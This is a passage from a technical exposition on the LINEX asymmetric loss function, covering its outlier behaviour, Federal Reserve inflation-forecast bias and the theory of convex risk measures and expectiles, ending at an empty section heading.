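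The link to the variance is specific to LINEX. Christoffersen and Diebold also solve for the optimal forecast under tilted absolute error, which is a quantile. For normal outcomes, its bias is proportional to the standard deviation, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the best bias, whereas under LINEX the best bias quadruples. For losses with no closed-form solution, they propose writing the forecast as a polynomial in the current mean and variance and choosing the coefficients that minimise the average loss over a very long simulated series.

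The call-centre study gives some practical support for modelling the variance. Bastianin and colleagues tried fourteen models on daily calls to an Italian energy company (749 days), an Israeli bank (361 days) and a US bank (893 days), scoring them with a loss that can penalise over-forecasts and under-forecasts differently. They preferred models in which the variance changes over time, for point forecasts as well as for whole distributions. A shifting bias probably doesn't fully explain this preference, because they found no clear evidence of changing variance in the Israeli data.

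### Robust on one side only

LINEX has one nearly linear side, so it can be robust to extreme outcomes in one direction. Take the running example again, with the last outcome at 22 and then at 102:

| a | Optimal forecast, last outcome 22 | Optimal forecast, last outcome 102 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| −0.1 | 3.74 | 4.06 |
| near 0 (squared error) | 6 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 10.30 | 85.91 |
| 0.5 | 18.78 | 98.78 |

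With a = 0.5, adding 80 to the last outcome raises the mean by only 16 but the forecast by the full 80. Before the addition, the last outcome is 22 and contributes exp(11), or about 60,000, to the sum inside the logarithm, while the other four together contribute less than 18. The forecast is therefore almost exactly the largest outcome minus log(5)/a, which is 22 − 3.22.

With a = −0.5, the last outcome contributes exp(−11) when it is 22 and exp(−51) when it is 102, and both are negligible. The expected loss still rises from 2.11 to 10.11, because the penalty for missing that outcome grows roughly linearly with the size of the miss.

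The influence function makes the two sides explicit. For LINEX it works out as

IF(y) = (exp(a(y − T)) − 1)/a,

where T is the optimal forecast. When a is negative, the influence of a very high outcome can't exceed 1/|a|, which is 2 for a = −0.5. Adding a 1% probability of an outcome of one million therefore raises the forecast by about 0.02. For low outcomes the influence has no limit and grows exponentially, much faster than it does for the mean.

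LINEX resists outliers on one side, even when there are enough of them to overwhelm the median, but is extremely sensitive to outliers on the other. If we replace four of the five outcomes with a million and leave only the 0, the median becomes a million, but the LINEX forecast with a = −0.5 is 3.22. If we instead change only the 0 in the original data to −1,000, the forecast falls to −996.78, while the median remains 2.

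A negative a can substitute for Huber's loss only if the data can contain errors on the high side but not the low side. Someone who chooses a positive a to avoid underprediction has a worse problem, because a mistyped high value will pull the forecast up almost one for one.

### When the optimal forecast is infinite

For a positive a, the optimal forecast is finite only if E[exp(aY)] is finite, which requires the probability of high outcomes to fall fast enough to offset the exponential growth of the loss. Normal outcomes satisfy this for every a. For the gamma-distributed demand above, the probability of very high demand falls roughly like exp(−y), so the forecast is finite only when a is below 1. It is 2.77 at a = 0.5, 5.12 at a = 0.9 and 9.30 at a = 0.99.

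If outcomes follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for incomes, insurance claims and asset prices, every forecast has an infinite expected loss for any positive a, so there is no finite optimal forecast. Student's t distribution, a common model for heavy-tailed returns, has the same problem for both positive and negative a because both of its tails are too heavy. A negative a avoids this problem if the outcome can't fall below a fixed level, as with prices or demand.

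The problem is easy to miss because any finite sample gives a finite forecast. With n observations, the LINEX forecast is at least the largest observation minus log(n)/a. For a standard lognormal distribution, whose mean is 1.65, the largest of 1,000 observations is typically about 24.5, so with a = 0.5 the forecast is at least about 11. The largest of a million observations is typically about 125, which puts the forecast at 97 or more. The forecast keeps growing as more data are collected, without converging.

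### LINEX scores forecasts of exp(aY)

LINEX has a second interpretation, which explains the logarithm in its optimal forecast. The Itakura–Saito loss, which comes from speech processing, compares a positive forecast v with a positive outcome u:

S(v, u) = u/v − log(u/v) − 1.

Economists call it QLIKE and use it to score volatility forecasts, often without the terms that depend only on the outcome. If u = exp(aY) and v = exp(ax), the ratio u/v is exp(a(Y − x)), or exp(ae), and its logarithm is ae. The loss then becomes exp(ae) − ae − 1, which is LINEX.

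The Itakura–Saito loss is consistent for the mean, so the best v is E[exp(aY)]. Taking the log of this v and dividing by a gives the LINEX forecast x, which is therefore a mean taken on an exponential scale and converted back.

Many other scores are consistent for the mean. If φ is any strictly convex, differentiable function, the score

S(v, u) = φ(u) − φ(v) − φ′(v)(u − v)

is lowest on average when v is the mean of u, provided the expectations are finite. Scores of this form are known as Bregman losses. Itakura–Saito uses φ(u) = −log u, and squared error uses φ(u) = u². Each one, applied to exp(aY) and exp(ax), gives a score with the same optimal forecast as LINEX. Only LINEX, up to a constant factor, depends on the error alone. A score of that kind must depend on u and v only through their ratio, which forces φ″(v) to be proportional to 1/v², and −log v is the function with that property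 (apart from a linear term, which has no effect on the score).

The choice among these scores matters when no forecaster gives the optimal forecast. In the earlier example, the outcome is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and a = 0.5, so the optimal forecast is 11. If one forecaster says 10 and another says 12, their expected LINEX losses are 0.649 and 0.607, so the second wins. Under the squared error between exp(aY) and exp(ax), the first wins, because the mean of exp(aY) is about 245 and the two forecasts correspond to 148 and 403. Both scores rank 11 best, but they rank 10 and 12 in opposite orders. Squared error on this scale also requires E[exp(2aY)] to be finite, which rules out more distributions than LINEX does.

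Forecasting a quantity from a model of its logarithm requires converting back with an exponential. If log Y is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the mean of Y is exp(μ + σ²/2), so exp(μ) is too low. The missing σ²/2 is the LINEX correction for log Y with a = 1. Titova lists LINEX-based forecasts among the possible corrections for this bias.

### Working out a forecaster's loss from past forecasts

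Economists have also worked backward from records of past forecasts to the loss that would make those forecasts sensible. They did this because published forecasts often fail the standard test of rationality, which checks that the errors average zero and are unrelated to information the forecaster had at the time. That test assumes squared error, so a rational forecaster with an asymmetric loss should fail it.

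Even a mildly asymmetric loss can be enough to make a rational forecaster fail a standard test of rationality. Suppose the errors are normal and independent, and the loss from underpredicting by one standard deviation is 31% larger than the loss from overpredicting by the same amount. Under LINEX this corresponds to aσ = 0.4, so the best bias is 0.2 standard deviations. With 100 forecasts, the expected t-statistic for that bias is 2, the usual threshold for rejecting rationality. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, conclude more generally that the standard tests have little ability to distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one with asymmetric loss.

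In another 2005 paper, the same economists proposed estimating the asymmetry. Instead of LINEX, they used a flexible loss that equals α|e|^p when the outcome is above the forecast and (1 − α)|e|^p when it is below, with α between 0 and 1. This loss is tilted absolute error when p = 1 and tilted squared error when p = 2. It is symmetric when α is one half.

For p = 2, a forecast is optimal when α times the average amount by which outcomes exceed it equals (1 − α) times the average amount by which they fall short. An observer who has the forecasts and the outcomes can compute both averages and solve for α. If the shortfalls total four times the excesses, α is 0.8, and the forecaster must consider an underprediction four times as bad as an overprediction of the same size.

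This calculation alone can't show that a forecaster is rational, because almost any biased record has some α that fits. A test of rationality adds the requirement that the derivative of the loss be unrelated to past errors and other people's forecasts. A single α has to satisfy all those conditions at once, and Hansen's J test checks whether it does. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann applied the method to International Monetary Fund and OECD forecasts of government budget deficits in the G7 countries. Allowing for asymmetric loss could significantly change the conclusion about whether those forecasts were rational.

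The answer also depends on p, which the observer has to choose. Suppose a forecaster reports 5 for the five outcomes in the running example. Under tilted absolute error, 5 is optimal if α is between 0.6 and 0.8, so the forecaster must penalize underprediction more heavily. Under tilted squared error, the outcomes exceed 5 by 17 in total and fall short of it by 12, which gives α = 12/29, or about 0.41, so the forecaster must penalize overprediction more heavily. The conclusions differ because 5 is above the median and below the mean. A forecaster who reports the median of a skewed distribution can therefore appear to be minimizing an asymmetric squared error.

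In a thesis chapter with Róbert Lieli and Maxwell Stinchcombe, Grolmusz (2023) describes a "serious identification problem" in estimating the 2005 asymmetry parameter. In another chapter, Grolmusz finds that stock analysts' forecasts are biased and estimates an asymmetry parameter for them.

### The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts

The best-known application is to the US Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. Before each meeting of the Fed's interest-rate committee, its staff prepares forecasts in a document called the Greenbook, which the Fed releases about five years later. Capistrán (2008), in *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts*, studied the inflation forecasts from the fourth quarter of 1968 to the second quarter of 1998. They tended to be too low until Paul Volcker became chairman in August 1979 and too high afterwards.

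The working paper behind the article, Capistrán Carmona (2005), *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts*, covers forecasts for the current quarter and up to four quarters ahead. After 1979 the forecasts were too high by about half a percentage point on average. Christina and David Romer had earlier found no bias in forecasts up to 1991. Capistrán Carmona attributes this to errors from the two periods cancelling out, because the forecasts were on average too low before 1979 and too high after it.

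The later forecasts also seemed to neglect information. For the current quarter, the best combination after 1979 was a simple average of the Fed's forecast and the median of a survey of professional forecasters. Under squared error, adding the survey would not have improved a forecast that already used all the available information.

Capistrán Carmona uses LINEX to explain how a cautious central bank could produce such a bias. In the model, the bank's loss depends on the gap between inflation and its target, and the loss is larger when inflation is above the target than when it is the same distance below. The bank sets interest rates so that expected inflation is below the target by a/2 times the variance of inflation. Its optimal forecast equals the target, so the forecast is above expected inflation by the same amount.

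If inflation has a standard deviation of one percentage point around its expected value, the observed bias of half a point would require roughly a = 1. The loss from underpredicting inflation by one point would then be about twice the loss from overpredicting it by one point, and for two-point misses the ratio would be nearly four.

The estimates use tilted squared error, because LINEX gives a simple formula only when inflation is normally distributed. Capistrán Carmona finds that the Fed's loss from underpredicting inflation was four times its loss from overpredicting by the same amount after Volcker's appointment (α = 0.8), and a third as large before it (α = 0.25). With those asymmetries, the test using past errors and the survey forecasts does not reject rationality in either period.

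The model relies on strong assumptions to link a bank's preferences to its staff's forecasts. The bank must set policy so that the forecast equals its target, and the target must vary over time, since otherwise the forecast would never change. The Fed had no published target in those years, so nobody can check this directly. The staff also prepare the Greenbook forecasts under an assumed path for monetary policy, and they may not share the committee's view of which mistakes are worse.

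Later work changed the picture. Caunedo, DiCecio and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetry, Complementarities, and State Dependence in Federal Reserve Forecasts*, argue that the Fed doesn't judge its inflation, output and unemployment forecasts separately. In their loss the errors interact. For two forecasts with errors e₁ and e₂, one version is

L = e₁² + e₂² + (τ₁e₁ + τ₂e₂)√(e₁² + e₂²),

where τ₁ and τ₂ measure the asymmetry of each variable. Suppose the loss is symmetric in inflation (τ₁ = 0) but underpredicting unemployment is costly (τ₂ = 0.5). If unemployment is 4 above the forecast, an inflation miss of 3 in either direction adds 11 to the loss. If unemployment is 4 below the forecast, the same miss adds 7. A forecaster who takes this into account may bias the inflation forecast even though neither direction of inflation error is worse in itself.

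With this loss, Caunedo and colleagues find that the Fed's behaviour changed twice. It changed first at Volcker's appointment, as Capistrán found, and again at the end of the Volcker disinflation, when the calmer period known as the Great Moderation began. During the Great Moderation, the loss for inflation errors looks symmetric, so most of the asymmetry that earlier studies found after 1979 comes from the few years when Volcker was bringing inflation down.

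Interest-rate decisions offer evidence that doesn't rely on the forecasts. In a linear economy, a central bank with squared-error preferences should respond linearly to inflation, while one with asymmetric preferences should respond more strongly to deviations in the direction it fears. *Non-Linear Monetary Policy Rules* (2002) reports a non-linear rule for the US after 1983 but not before 1979. That fits a cautious Fed after Volcker's appointment but doesn't support the reversed asymmetry before it. The non-linear rule is also ambiguous evidence of asymmetric preferences, because a non-linear relation between inflation and output can produce one even when preferences are symmetric.

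### Asymmetric costs or plain error

Forecasts can be biased because the forecaster shades them on purpose or because the forecaster is mistaken, and the Fed's record fits both explanations. Inflation broadly rose before 1979 and fell in the years afterward, so staff who were slow to notice each trend would have forecast too low in the first period and too high in the second. Capistrán Carmona considers slow learning and argues that it can't easily explain why the bias lasted so long or changed sign. The duration is good evidence against slow learning, since nearly two decades is a long time to keep making the same mistake. The change of sign is weaker evidence, because slow learning would also produce it when the inflation trend reversed.

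The variance can help distinguish deliberate bias from a constant error. Under LINEX with normal outcomes, the average error should be −aσ²/2, where σ² is the variance the forecaster expected at the time. Plotted against that variance, a deliberately biased forecaster's errors should lie around a line through the origin with slope −a/2. A forecaster who is always half a point too high would have the same average error in calm and volatile periods. Forecasts for more distant dates provide another check, because they are usually more uncertain and so should be more biased if the bias is deliberate.

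This test can fail in two ways. First, a forecaster with tilted absolute error or tilted squared error also biases forecasts on purpose, but the bias varies with the standard deviation rather than the variance, so a researcher who assumes LINEX may wrongly judge a rational forecaster irrational. Second, people may make larger mistakes in volatile times, which can look like deliberate bias. During the Volcker disinflation, inflation was unusually uncertain and falling quickly, so caution and slow learning would both produce large overpredictions.

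The second change that Caunedo and colleagues found, which they interpret as a change in what the Fed cared about, could also come from a fall in volatility. Under LINEX, the bias measured in standard deviations is aσ/2, which shrinks when volatility falls. A central bank with the same a throughout would therefore look strongly asymmetric during the disinflation and nearly symmetric in the calmer years that followed, at least to an observer who fits a tilted squared-error loss. Falling volatility can't explain the change of sign in 1979, because the variance is never negative. That change requires a different sign for a, or a mistake in at least one of the periods.

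According to Patton and Timmermann, a researcher who doesn't know the loss can still test whether forecasts are optimal, but only by assuming more about how the outcomes arise. For example, if the outcome's distribution changes over time only in its mean, the best bias is constant under any loss that depends only on the error. Errors that vary predictably would then be evidence that the forecasts aren't optimal under any such loss. If the variance changes too, this test no longer works without a further assumption about the loss.

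When an inflation target is published, researchers can compare inflation with it instead of inferring the target from the forecasts. Capistrán Carmona describes a 2003 study in which Francisco Ruge-Murcia tested for asymmetric preferences in 21 OECD countries. Ruge-Murcia found them for Canada, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which all had inflation targets by then, but could not reject symmetric preferences for the rest, including the United States. He had to assume that inflation is normally distributed, though, and Capistrán Carmona warns that the results may partly reflect the failure of that assumption.

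## 1999 to 2016: when an optimal forecast is a convex risk measure

Economists used LINEX to explain forecasts that are biased on purpose. Financial mathematicians arrived at the formula for the optimal LINEX forecast, (1/a) log E[exp(aY)], from a different problem: how much capital a bank or insurer should hold against an uncertain loss Y. A *risk measure* is a rule ρ that assigns to each uncertain loss the amount of money that would make it acceptable to a supervisor. An optimal forecast is also a single number computed from a distribution, so some forecasts might serve as capital requirements. Few do, because of the shape of ψ rather than the shape of the loss function.

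From here on, the outcome Y is a loss, so high values are bad. Much of the literature uses gains instead, so the formulas below reverse its signs where necessary.

Value at Risk was for a long time the standard risk measure in practice. At the 95% level, it is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with a probability of at most 5%. This is a quantile, so it is an optimal forecast under tilted absolute error. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, point out that Value at Risk does not depend on the size of losses beyond the threshold and that it can penalize diversification. Suppose a loan loses 100 with a probability of 4% and nothing otherwise. Its 95% Value at Risk is 0. An investor who splits the money between two independent loans of this kind loses 50 or more with a probability of 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the Value at Risk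 is 50. Splitting the money reduces the probability of losing 100 from 4% to 0.16%, but it raises the capital requirement from 0 to 50.

### The axioms

In 1999, Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath approached the problem by listing the properties that a risk measure ought to have. In current form, for any losses Y and Z, they are:

- Monotonicity: if Y is at most Z in every scenario, then ρ(Y) ≤ ρ(Z).
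- Translation: ρ(Y + c) = ρ(Y) + c for any sure amount c.
- Convexity: ρ(λY + (1 − λ)Z) ≤ λρ(Y) + (1 − λ)ρ(Z) for any λ between 0 and 1.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(tY) = tρ(Y) for any t > 0.

A *convex risk measure* satisfies monotonicity, translation and convexity. If it is also positively homogeneous, it is *coherent*.

A risk measure that satisfies the translation axiom and does not penalize diversification must be convex. *Submodular Risk Measures* (Wang and Yu, 2026) represents diversification by quasi-convexity, which is weaker than convexity. It requires only that a blend of two positions is no riskier than the riskier of the two. Take any positions Y and Z and subtract from each its own risk. By the translation axiom, both adjusted positions have a risk of zero, so quasi-convexity gives their blend, with weights λ and 1 − λ, a risk of at most zero. Adding the subtracted amounts back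 in the same proportions gives the convexity inequality.

Positive homogeneity is harder to defend because it implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable when multiplied by a million, which Föllmer and Weber call financially questionable. Around 2002 several researchers, including Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied, dropped this requirement and studied convex risk measures in general.

### Shortfall risk measures and LINEX

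Föllmer and Schied's 2002 construction starts from a function l that is convex and increasing, and a threshold l₀. The *shortfall risk measure* is the smallest amount of capital m for which

E[l(Y − m)] ≤ l₀.

The capital covers part of the loss, l penalizes the rest, and the supervisor accepts the position once the average penalty falls to l₀. Föllmer and Schied call l a loss function, but it corresponds to ψ here, not to L. If we set ψ(e) = l(e) − l₀, the capital m solves E[ψ(Y − m)] = 0, which is the condition for an optimal forecast.

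For LINEX with a positive a, choose l(e) = exp(ae) and l₀ = 1. The condition becomes E[exp(a(Y − m))] ≤ 1, and the smallest m that meets it is the optimal LINEX forecast, which is therefore a shortfall risk measure. The name *entropic risk measure* comes from a second formula for the same number,

ρ(Y) = max over Q of { E_Q[Y] − H(Q|P)/a }.

Here P is the forecaster's distribution, Q is any alternative to it, E_Q is the average under Q, and H(Q|P) is the relative entropy, which measures how far Q is from P. The risk is the largest value, over all alternatives, of the average loss minus a deduction that is larger for less plausible alternatives. For the five equally likely outcomes 0, 1, 2, 5 and 22 with a = 0.1, the worst alternative raises the probability of 22 from 20% to 64%, which gives an average loss of 15.0. Subtracting the deduction of 4.7 gives the LINEX forecast of 10.3. A larger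 a makes the deduction smaller, so the risk rises from the mean as a approaches zero to the largest possible loss as a grows without limit.

The entropic risk measure is not positively homogeneous. If every outcome in the example doubles, the forecast rises from 10.3 to 28.7, well over double. This is an advantage for someone who thinks that doubling a position more than doubles its danger. By a result that goes back to Bruno de Finetti in 1931, the entropic risk measure and its limiting case, the mean, are the only convex risk measures that are also certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person with a given utility function finds as good as the gamble.

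Insurance mathematicians already knew the general construction. Bellini, Klar and colleagues (2014) point out in *Generalized quantiles as risk measures* that E[ψ(Y − x)] = 0 is the "zero utility" principle for setting premiums, where x is the premium at which an insurer is indifferent between taking on the loss and declining it.

### A convex loss is not enough

A LINEX loss is convex whatever the sign of a, but it gives a convex risk measure only when a is positive. The difference is easy to miss because a convex loss L guarantees several of the properties that a convex risk measure needs.

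Bellini and colleagues prove that the optimal forecast under a convex loss satisfies translation and monotonicity. If the outcome and the forecast both rise by c, every error stays the same, so the best forecast rises by c. If the outcome rises in some scenarios and falls in none, E[ψ(Y − x)] doesn't fall at any x, because ψ never decreases. The best forecast, which is the point where E[ψ(Y − x)] crosses zero, therefore can't fall.

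A convex loss also makes the smallest expected loss, D(Y) = min over x of E[L(Y − x)], a *convex deviation measure*. A deviation measure describes spread, so it is zero when Y is constant and does not change when we add a constant to Y. For squared error, D is the variance, and for absolute error it is the average distance from the median. To see that D is convex, note that if x_Y and x_Z are the best forecasts for Y and Z, we can forecast the blend λY + (1 − λ)Z with λx_Y + (1 − λ)x_Z. Each error is then the same blend of the two original errors. Because L is convex, the expected loss of this forecast is at most λD(Y) + (1 − λ)D(Z), and the best forecast for the blend can do no worse.

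This does not make the forecast itself convex. Suppose three scenarios are equally likely. Position Y loses 0, 0 and 3 in them, position Z loses 0, 3 and 0, and a position combining half of each loses 0, 1.5 and 1.5.

| Loss function | ψ convex? | Optimal forecast, Y or Z alone | Optimal forecast, half of each | Smallest expected loss, Y or Z alone | Smallest expected loss, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
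| Absolute error | no | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| LINEX, a = −0.5 | no | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Squared error | yes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| LINEX, a = 0.5 | yes | 1.54 | 1.11 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

Diversification lowers the smallest expected loss in every row. But it raises the optimal forecast under absolute error and under LINEX with a negative a, so a supervisor who used that forecast as a capital requirement would demand more capital for the safer position.

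### Why ψ must be convex

Proposition 6 of Bellini and colleagues turns this pattern into a theorem. They write the loss in two pieces,

L(e) = αΦ₁(e) for e ≥ 0, and L(e) = (1 − α)Φ₂(−e) for e < 0,

with α between 0 and 1. They assume that Φ₁ and Φ₂ are strictly convex and differentiable, equal 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, and have zero slope at 0. The expected loss must also stay finite however much we scale the outcome up. Under these assumptions ψ is continuous and strictly increasing, ψ(0) = 0, and E[ψ(Y − x)] = 0 has exactly one solution. LINEX fits this form after multiplication by a constant. With a = 0.5, for instance, α is about 0.58. Absolute error doesn't fit, because its Φ is a straight line.

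The optimal forecast satisfies the monotonicity and translation axioms whether or not ψ is convex. It also satisfies the convexity axiom, and is therefore a convex risk measure, if and only if ψ is convex.

To show that a convex ψ is sufficient, forecast the blend λY + (1 − λ)Z with m = λx_Y + (1 − λ)x_Z, as before. The error is λ(Y − x_Y) + (1 − λ)(Z − x_Z). If ψ is convex, then

E[ψ(error)] ≤ λE[ψ(Y − x_Y)] + (1 − λ)E[ψ(Z − x_Z)] = 0,

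where both terms on the right vanish because x_Y and x_Z are optimal. The average pull on the forecast at m is zero or downward, so the optimal forecast for the blend is at most m. That is the convexity axiom.

The proof that a convex ψ is necessary builds a counterexample for every other ψ. If ψ is not convex, there are two values u and v for which ψ at the midpoint is higher than the average of ψ(u) and ψ(v). Choose a third value z and a probability p such that

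pψ(z) + (1 − p)ψ((u + v)/2) = 0.

This is always possible: z needs to be on the opposite side of zero from the midpoint, or at zero if the midpoint is. Now let Y and Z both equal z with probability p. In the remaining cases one of them equals u and the other v, with equal chances of either arrangement. Half of each position then loses z with probability p and (u + v)/2 otherwise, so its optimal forecast is exactly 0. For Y alone, the average of ψ is

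pψ(z) + (1 − p)(ψ(u) + ψ(v))/2,

which is negative, so the optimal forecast for Y is below 0. The same holds for Z, which has the same distribution. The blend therefore has a higher risk than either position, and convexity fails. The three-scenario example has the same design, with z = 0, u = 0 and v = 3.

If ψ is convex, the loss must grow at least as fast as a quadratic when the outcome is above the forecast, and no faster than a quadratic when it is below. A loss that penalizes large errors more harshly in both directions therefore fails. For example, e⁴ has ψ(e) = 4e³, which is convex above zero but concave below it. For any symmetric loss, ψ(−e) = −ψ(e), so if ψ is convex on one side of zero, it is concave on the other. It can be convex on both sides only if it is a straight line, which makes squared error the only symmetric loss that qualifies and excludes Huber's.

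For LINEX, the second derivative of ψ is a³exp(ae), which has the same sign as a. When a is negative, ψ is concave. Bellini and colleagues show that this reverses the convexity inequality, so the forecast for a blend is never below the blend of the forecasts.

*Constructing elicitable risk measures* (Ince, Moresco and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to scoring functions that depend on more than the error. Let h be the rate at which the score falls as the forecast rises. If h is jointly convex in the forecast and the outcome, and the expected score has a strictly increasing derivative, then the optimal forecast is convex. The paper proves only a partial converse, that if the optimal forecast is convex, h must be convex in the outcome. For a loss applied to the error, h is ψ(Y − x) and the two convexity conditions are the same. For other scoring functions, h can be convex in the outcome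 without being jointly convex.

### Expectiles are the only coherent cases

If the risk measure must also be positively homogeneous, only the *expectiles* remain. An expectile, which Whitney Newey and James Powell introduced in 1987, is the optimal forecast under tilted squared error. Its level is the asymmetry parameter α, and the 1/2-expectile is the mean. Capistrán Carmona's estimate of α = 0.8 for the Federal Reserve after 1979 amounts to treating the Fed's forecasts as 0.8-expectiles of inflation.

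Bellini and colleagues derive the result in two steps. Suppose Y is either a negative number δ or a positive number γ, with probabilities that make the optimal forecast exactly 0. Positive homogeneity requires the forecast to stay at 0 when we multiply both outcomes by any t > 0. The pulls of the two outcomes must therefore stay in balance at every scale, so

ψ(tδ)/ψ(tγ) = ψ(δ)/ψ(γ)

for every δ, γ and t. Only power functions satisfy this, with the same exponent on both sides of zero. The loss must then be α|e|^β above the forecast and (1 − α)|e|^β below it, for some β > 1.

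The theorem requires ψ to be convex. Here ψ is proportional to e^(β−1) for positive errors and to −|e|^(β−1) for negative ones, so it is convex on the positive side only if β is at least 2, and on the negative side only if β is at most 2. So β must be 2, and ψ consists of two straight lines, with slope 2(1 − α) below zero and 2α above. It is convex if the slope doesn't fall at zero, which requires α ≥ 1/2.

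In the three-scenario example, the 0.8-expectile is 2 for each position and 1.33 for a portfolio holding half of each. The 0.2-expectile rises from 0.33 to 0.5, which violates convexity.

For the five outcomes 0, 1, 2, 5 and 22, the 0.8-expectile is 12. It is also the weighted average in which outcomes above the forecast count α/(1 − α) = 4 times as much as those below: (0 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 4 × 22)/8 = 12. Bellini and colleagues prove that this is the highest average possible when the largest weight is at most four times the smallest. Like the entropic risk measure, an expectile is therefore a worst case over alternative distributions, but it sets a hard limit on how far they may depart from the original, while the entropic risk measure applies a gradual penalty.

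The level α of an expectile is harder to choose than the level of a quantile because it is not a probability. Bellini and colleagues relate α to the probability of exceeding the expectile for losses with Pareto-like tails, where the probability of exceeding y falls roughly like y to the power −b, with b > 1. For α close to 1, the loss exceeds its α-expectile with a probability of about (b − 1)(1 − α). With b = 3, it exceeds the 0.99-expectile about 2% of the time, so the expectile is lower than the 99% quantile. If b is below 2, the variance is infinite and the expectile is higher than the quantile at the same level.

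### Starting from the risk measure

So far we have gone from a loss function to a risk measure. A supervisor who starts with a risk measure and wants to score forecasts of it has the reverse problem and needs to know which convex risk measures are elicitable.

An elicitable functional has *convex level sets*, as Kent Osband observed in 1985. If two distributions share the same value x, and a coin toss decides which of them generates the outcome, the combined distribution also has the value x. This follows from the same averaging of expected scores that showed the variance not to be elicitable. (A coin toss between two positions is not the same as holding half of each, which is what the convexity axiom is about.)

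This rules out *Expected Shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases, which Wang and Yu describe as the banking industry's standard measure of market risk. For example, the average of the worst half of outcomes is 1 for a sure loss of 1, and also 1 for a loss of 2 with probability 25% and 0 otherwise. A coin toss between them gives a loss of 2 with probability 12.5%, 1 with probability 50% and 0 otherwise, and the worst half then averages 1.25. Expected Shortfall is coherent, but it is not the unique optimal forecast under any scoring function. Föllmer and Weber note that researchers disagree about how much this matters for checking a bank's risk estimates against later losses.

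In 2006, Stefan Weber studied risk measures that satisfy the monotonicity and translation properties and depend only on the distribution of the loss. He showed that, under some regularity conditions, such a measure has the shortfall form for some increasing function l if a coin toss between two acceptable positions is always acceptable and one between two unacceptable positions never is. The measure is convex exactly when l is. In *Coherence and elicitability* (2013), Johanna Ziegel identified expectiles as the only elicitable coherent risk measures that depend only on the loss distribution, and noted that they were already implicit in Weber's work.

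Fabio Bellini and Valeria Bignozzi connected Weber's result to scoring in a paper published in 2015. They proved that if a convex risk measure is elicitable with a sufficiently regular scoring function, it is a shortfall risk measure with a convex l. They also gave a scoring function for each one. With l shifted so that l(0) and the threshold are both zero, it is

S(x, Y) = ∫ l(u) du, from u = 0 to u = Y − x.

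This is a loss applied to the error, and its derivative is l. The formula shows that, under Bellini and Bignozzi's conditions, more general scoring functions produce no convex risk measures beyond those already produced by losses applied to the error. The theorem about ψ left that question open. Other scores may still rank imperfect forecasters differently, as with the alternatives to LINEX.

Weber's conditions still excluded some cases, because one of them requires a sure amount that stays acceptable when any unacceptable loss is added with a small enough probability. Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues drop this condition for convex risk measures in *Risk measures with the CxLS property* (2014, journal version 2016). They find that convex level sets alone imply the shortfall form, though l may then be infinite. One of their examples is the mean or the worst possible loss minus 1, whichever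 is larger. Its l(e) equals e up to e = 1 and is infinite beyond that. For the five outcomes, this measure equals 21.

### The conflict with robustness

A convex ψ has an unwelcome consequence for anyone worried about outliers. Take any positive error e₀. Since ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, its graph beyond e₀ lies on or above the straight line from the origin through (e₀, ψ(e₀)), so

ψ(e) ≥ (e/e₀)ψ(e₀) for every e > e₀.

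Because ψ(e₀) is positive, ψ grows at least linearly. An outcome's influence on the forecast is proportional to ψ, so the influence of large losses is unbounded. For very low outcomes, ψ can level off, as it does under LINEX with a positive a. An optimal forecast that is a convex risk measure can therefore resist low outliers, but never high ones.

The table shows what happens to the running example if we add a 1% probability of a loss of 1,000.

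| Optimal forecast | ψ convex? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | no | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | yes | 6 | 15.9 |
| 0.8-expectile | yes | 12 | 44.6 |
| LINEX, a = 0.1 | yes | 10.3 | 954 |

In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) had found a similar conflict for weighted averages of quantiles, another class of risk measures. They started from 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio at the bank Société Générale. At the 99% level, Value at Risk was $8.887 million and Expected Shortfall was $9.291 million. When they added one more scenario and varied its size, the effect on Value at Risk was bounded, but the effect on Expected Shortfall grew in proportion to the new loss. Expected Shortfall here is roughly the average of the ten worst scenarios, so adding a $20 million loss raises it by about 12%.

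Their theorem uses Hampel's definition of robustness, under which a small change in the distribution behind the data must cause only a small change in the distribution of the estimates. A weighted average of quantiles, computed directly from past data, is robust only if it gives no weight to the most extreme quantiles at either end. For such an average to reward diversification, the weights must never decrease towards the worst losses. The two requirements are incompatible, because a weight of zero at the worst end would make all the other weights zero too.

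This result and the argument from ψ cover almost entirely different risk measures. Expected Shortfall is a weighted average of quantiles but not an optimal forecast. An expectile above the level 1/2 is an optimal forecast, but no fixed set of weights makes it a weighted average of quantiles. The mean is the only coherent risk measure that is both. The same conflict appears in both classes, which suggests that it comes from convexity itself and not from a particular way of constructing risk measures.

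Cont and colleagues also show that the estimation method matters as much as the choice of risk measure. If a bank fits a normal distribution to its data and calculates Value at Risk from the fitted curve, the influence of an extreme loss grows with its square. The robustness of Value at Risk therefore depends on taking the quantile directly from the data. As a compromise, they propose averaging Value at Risk over a range of levels that leaves out the most extreme ones. This average is not a coherent risk measure, although it can be numerically identical to Expected Shortfall in a given data set if the omitted range is smaller than one observation's share of the data.

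Another response is to give up convexity. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) examines risk measures that distort the probabilities, a class that includes Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall. Only four kinds of these measures have convex level sets. According to Föllmer and Weber's account of this work, only Value at Risk and the mean are elicitable, and requiring Hampel's robustness as well leaves only Value at Risk.

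### Degrees of robustness

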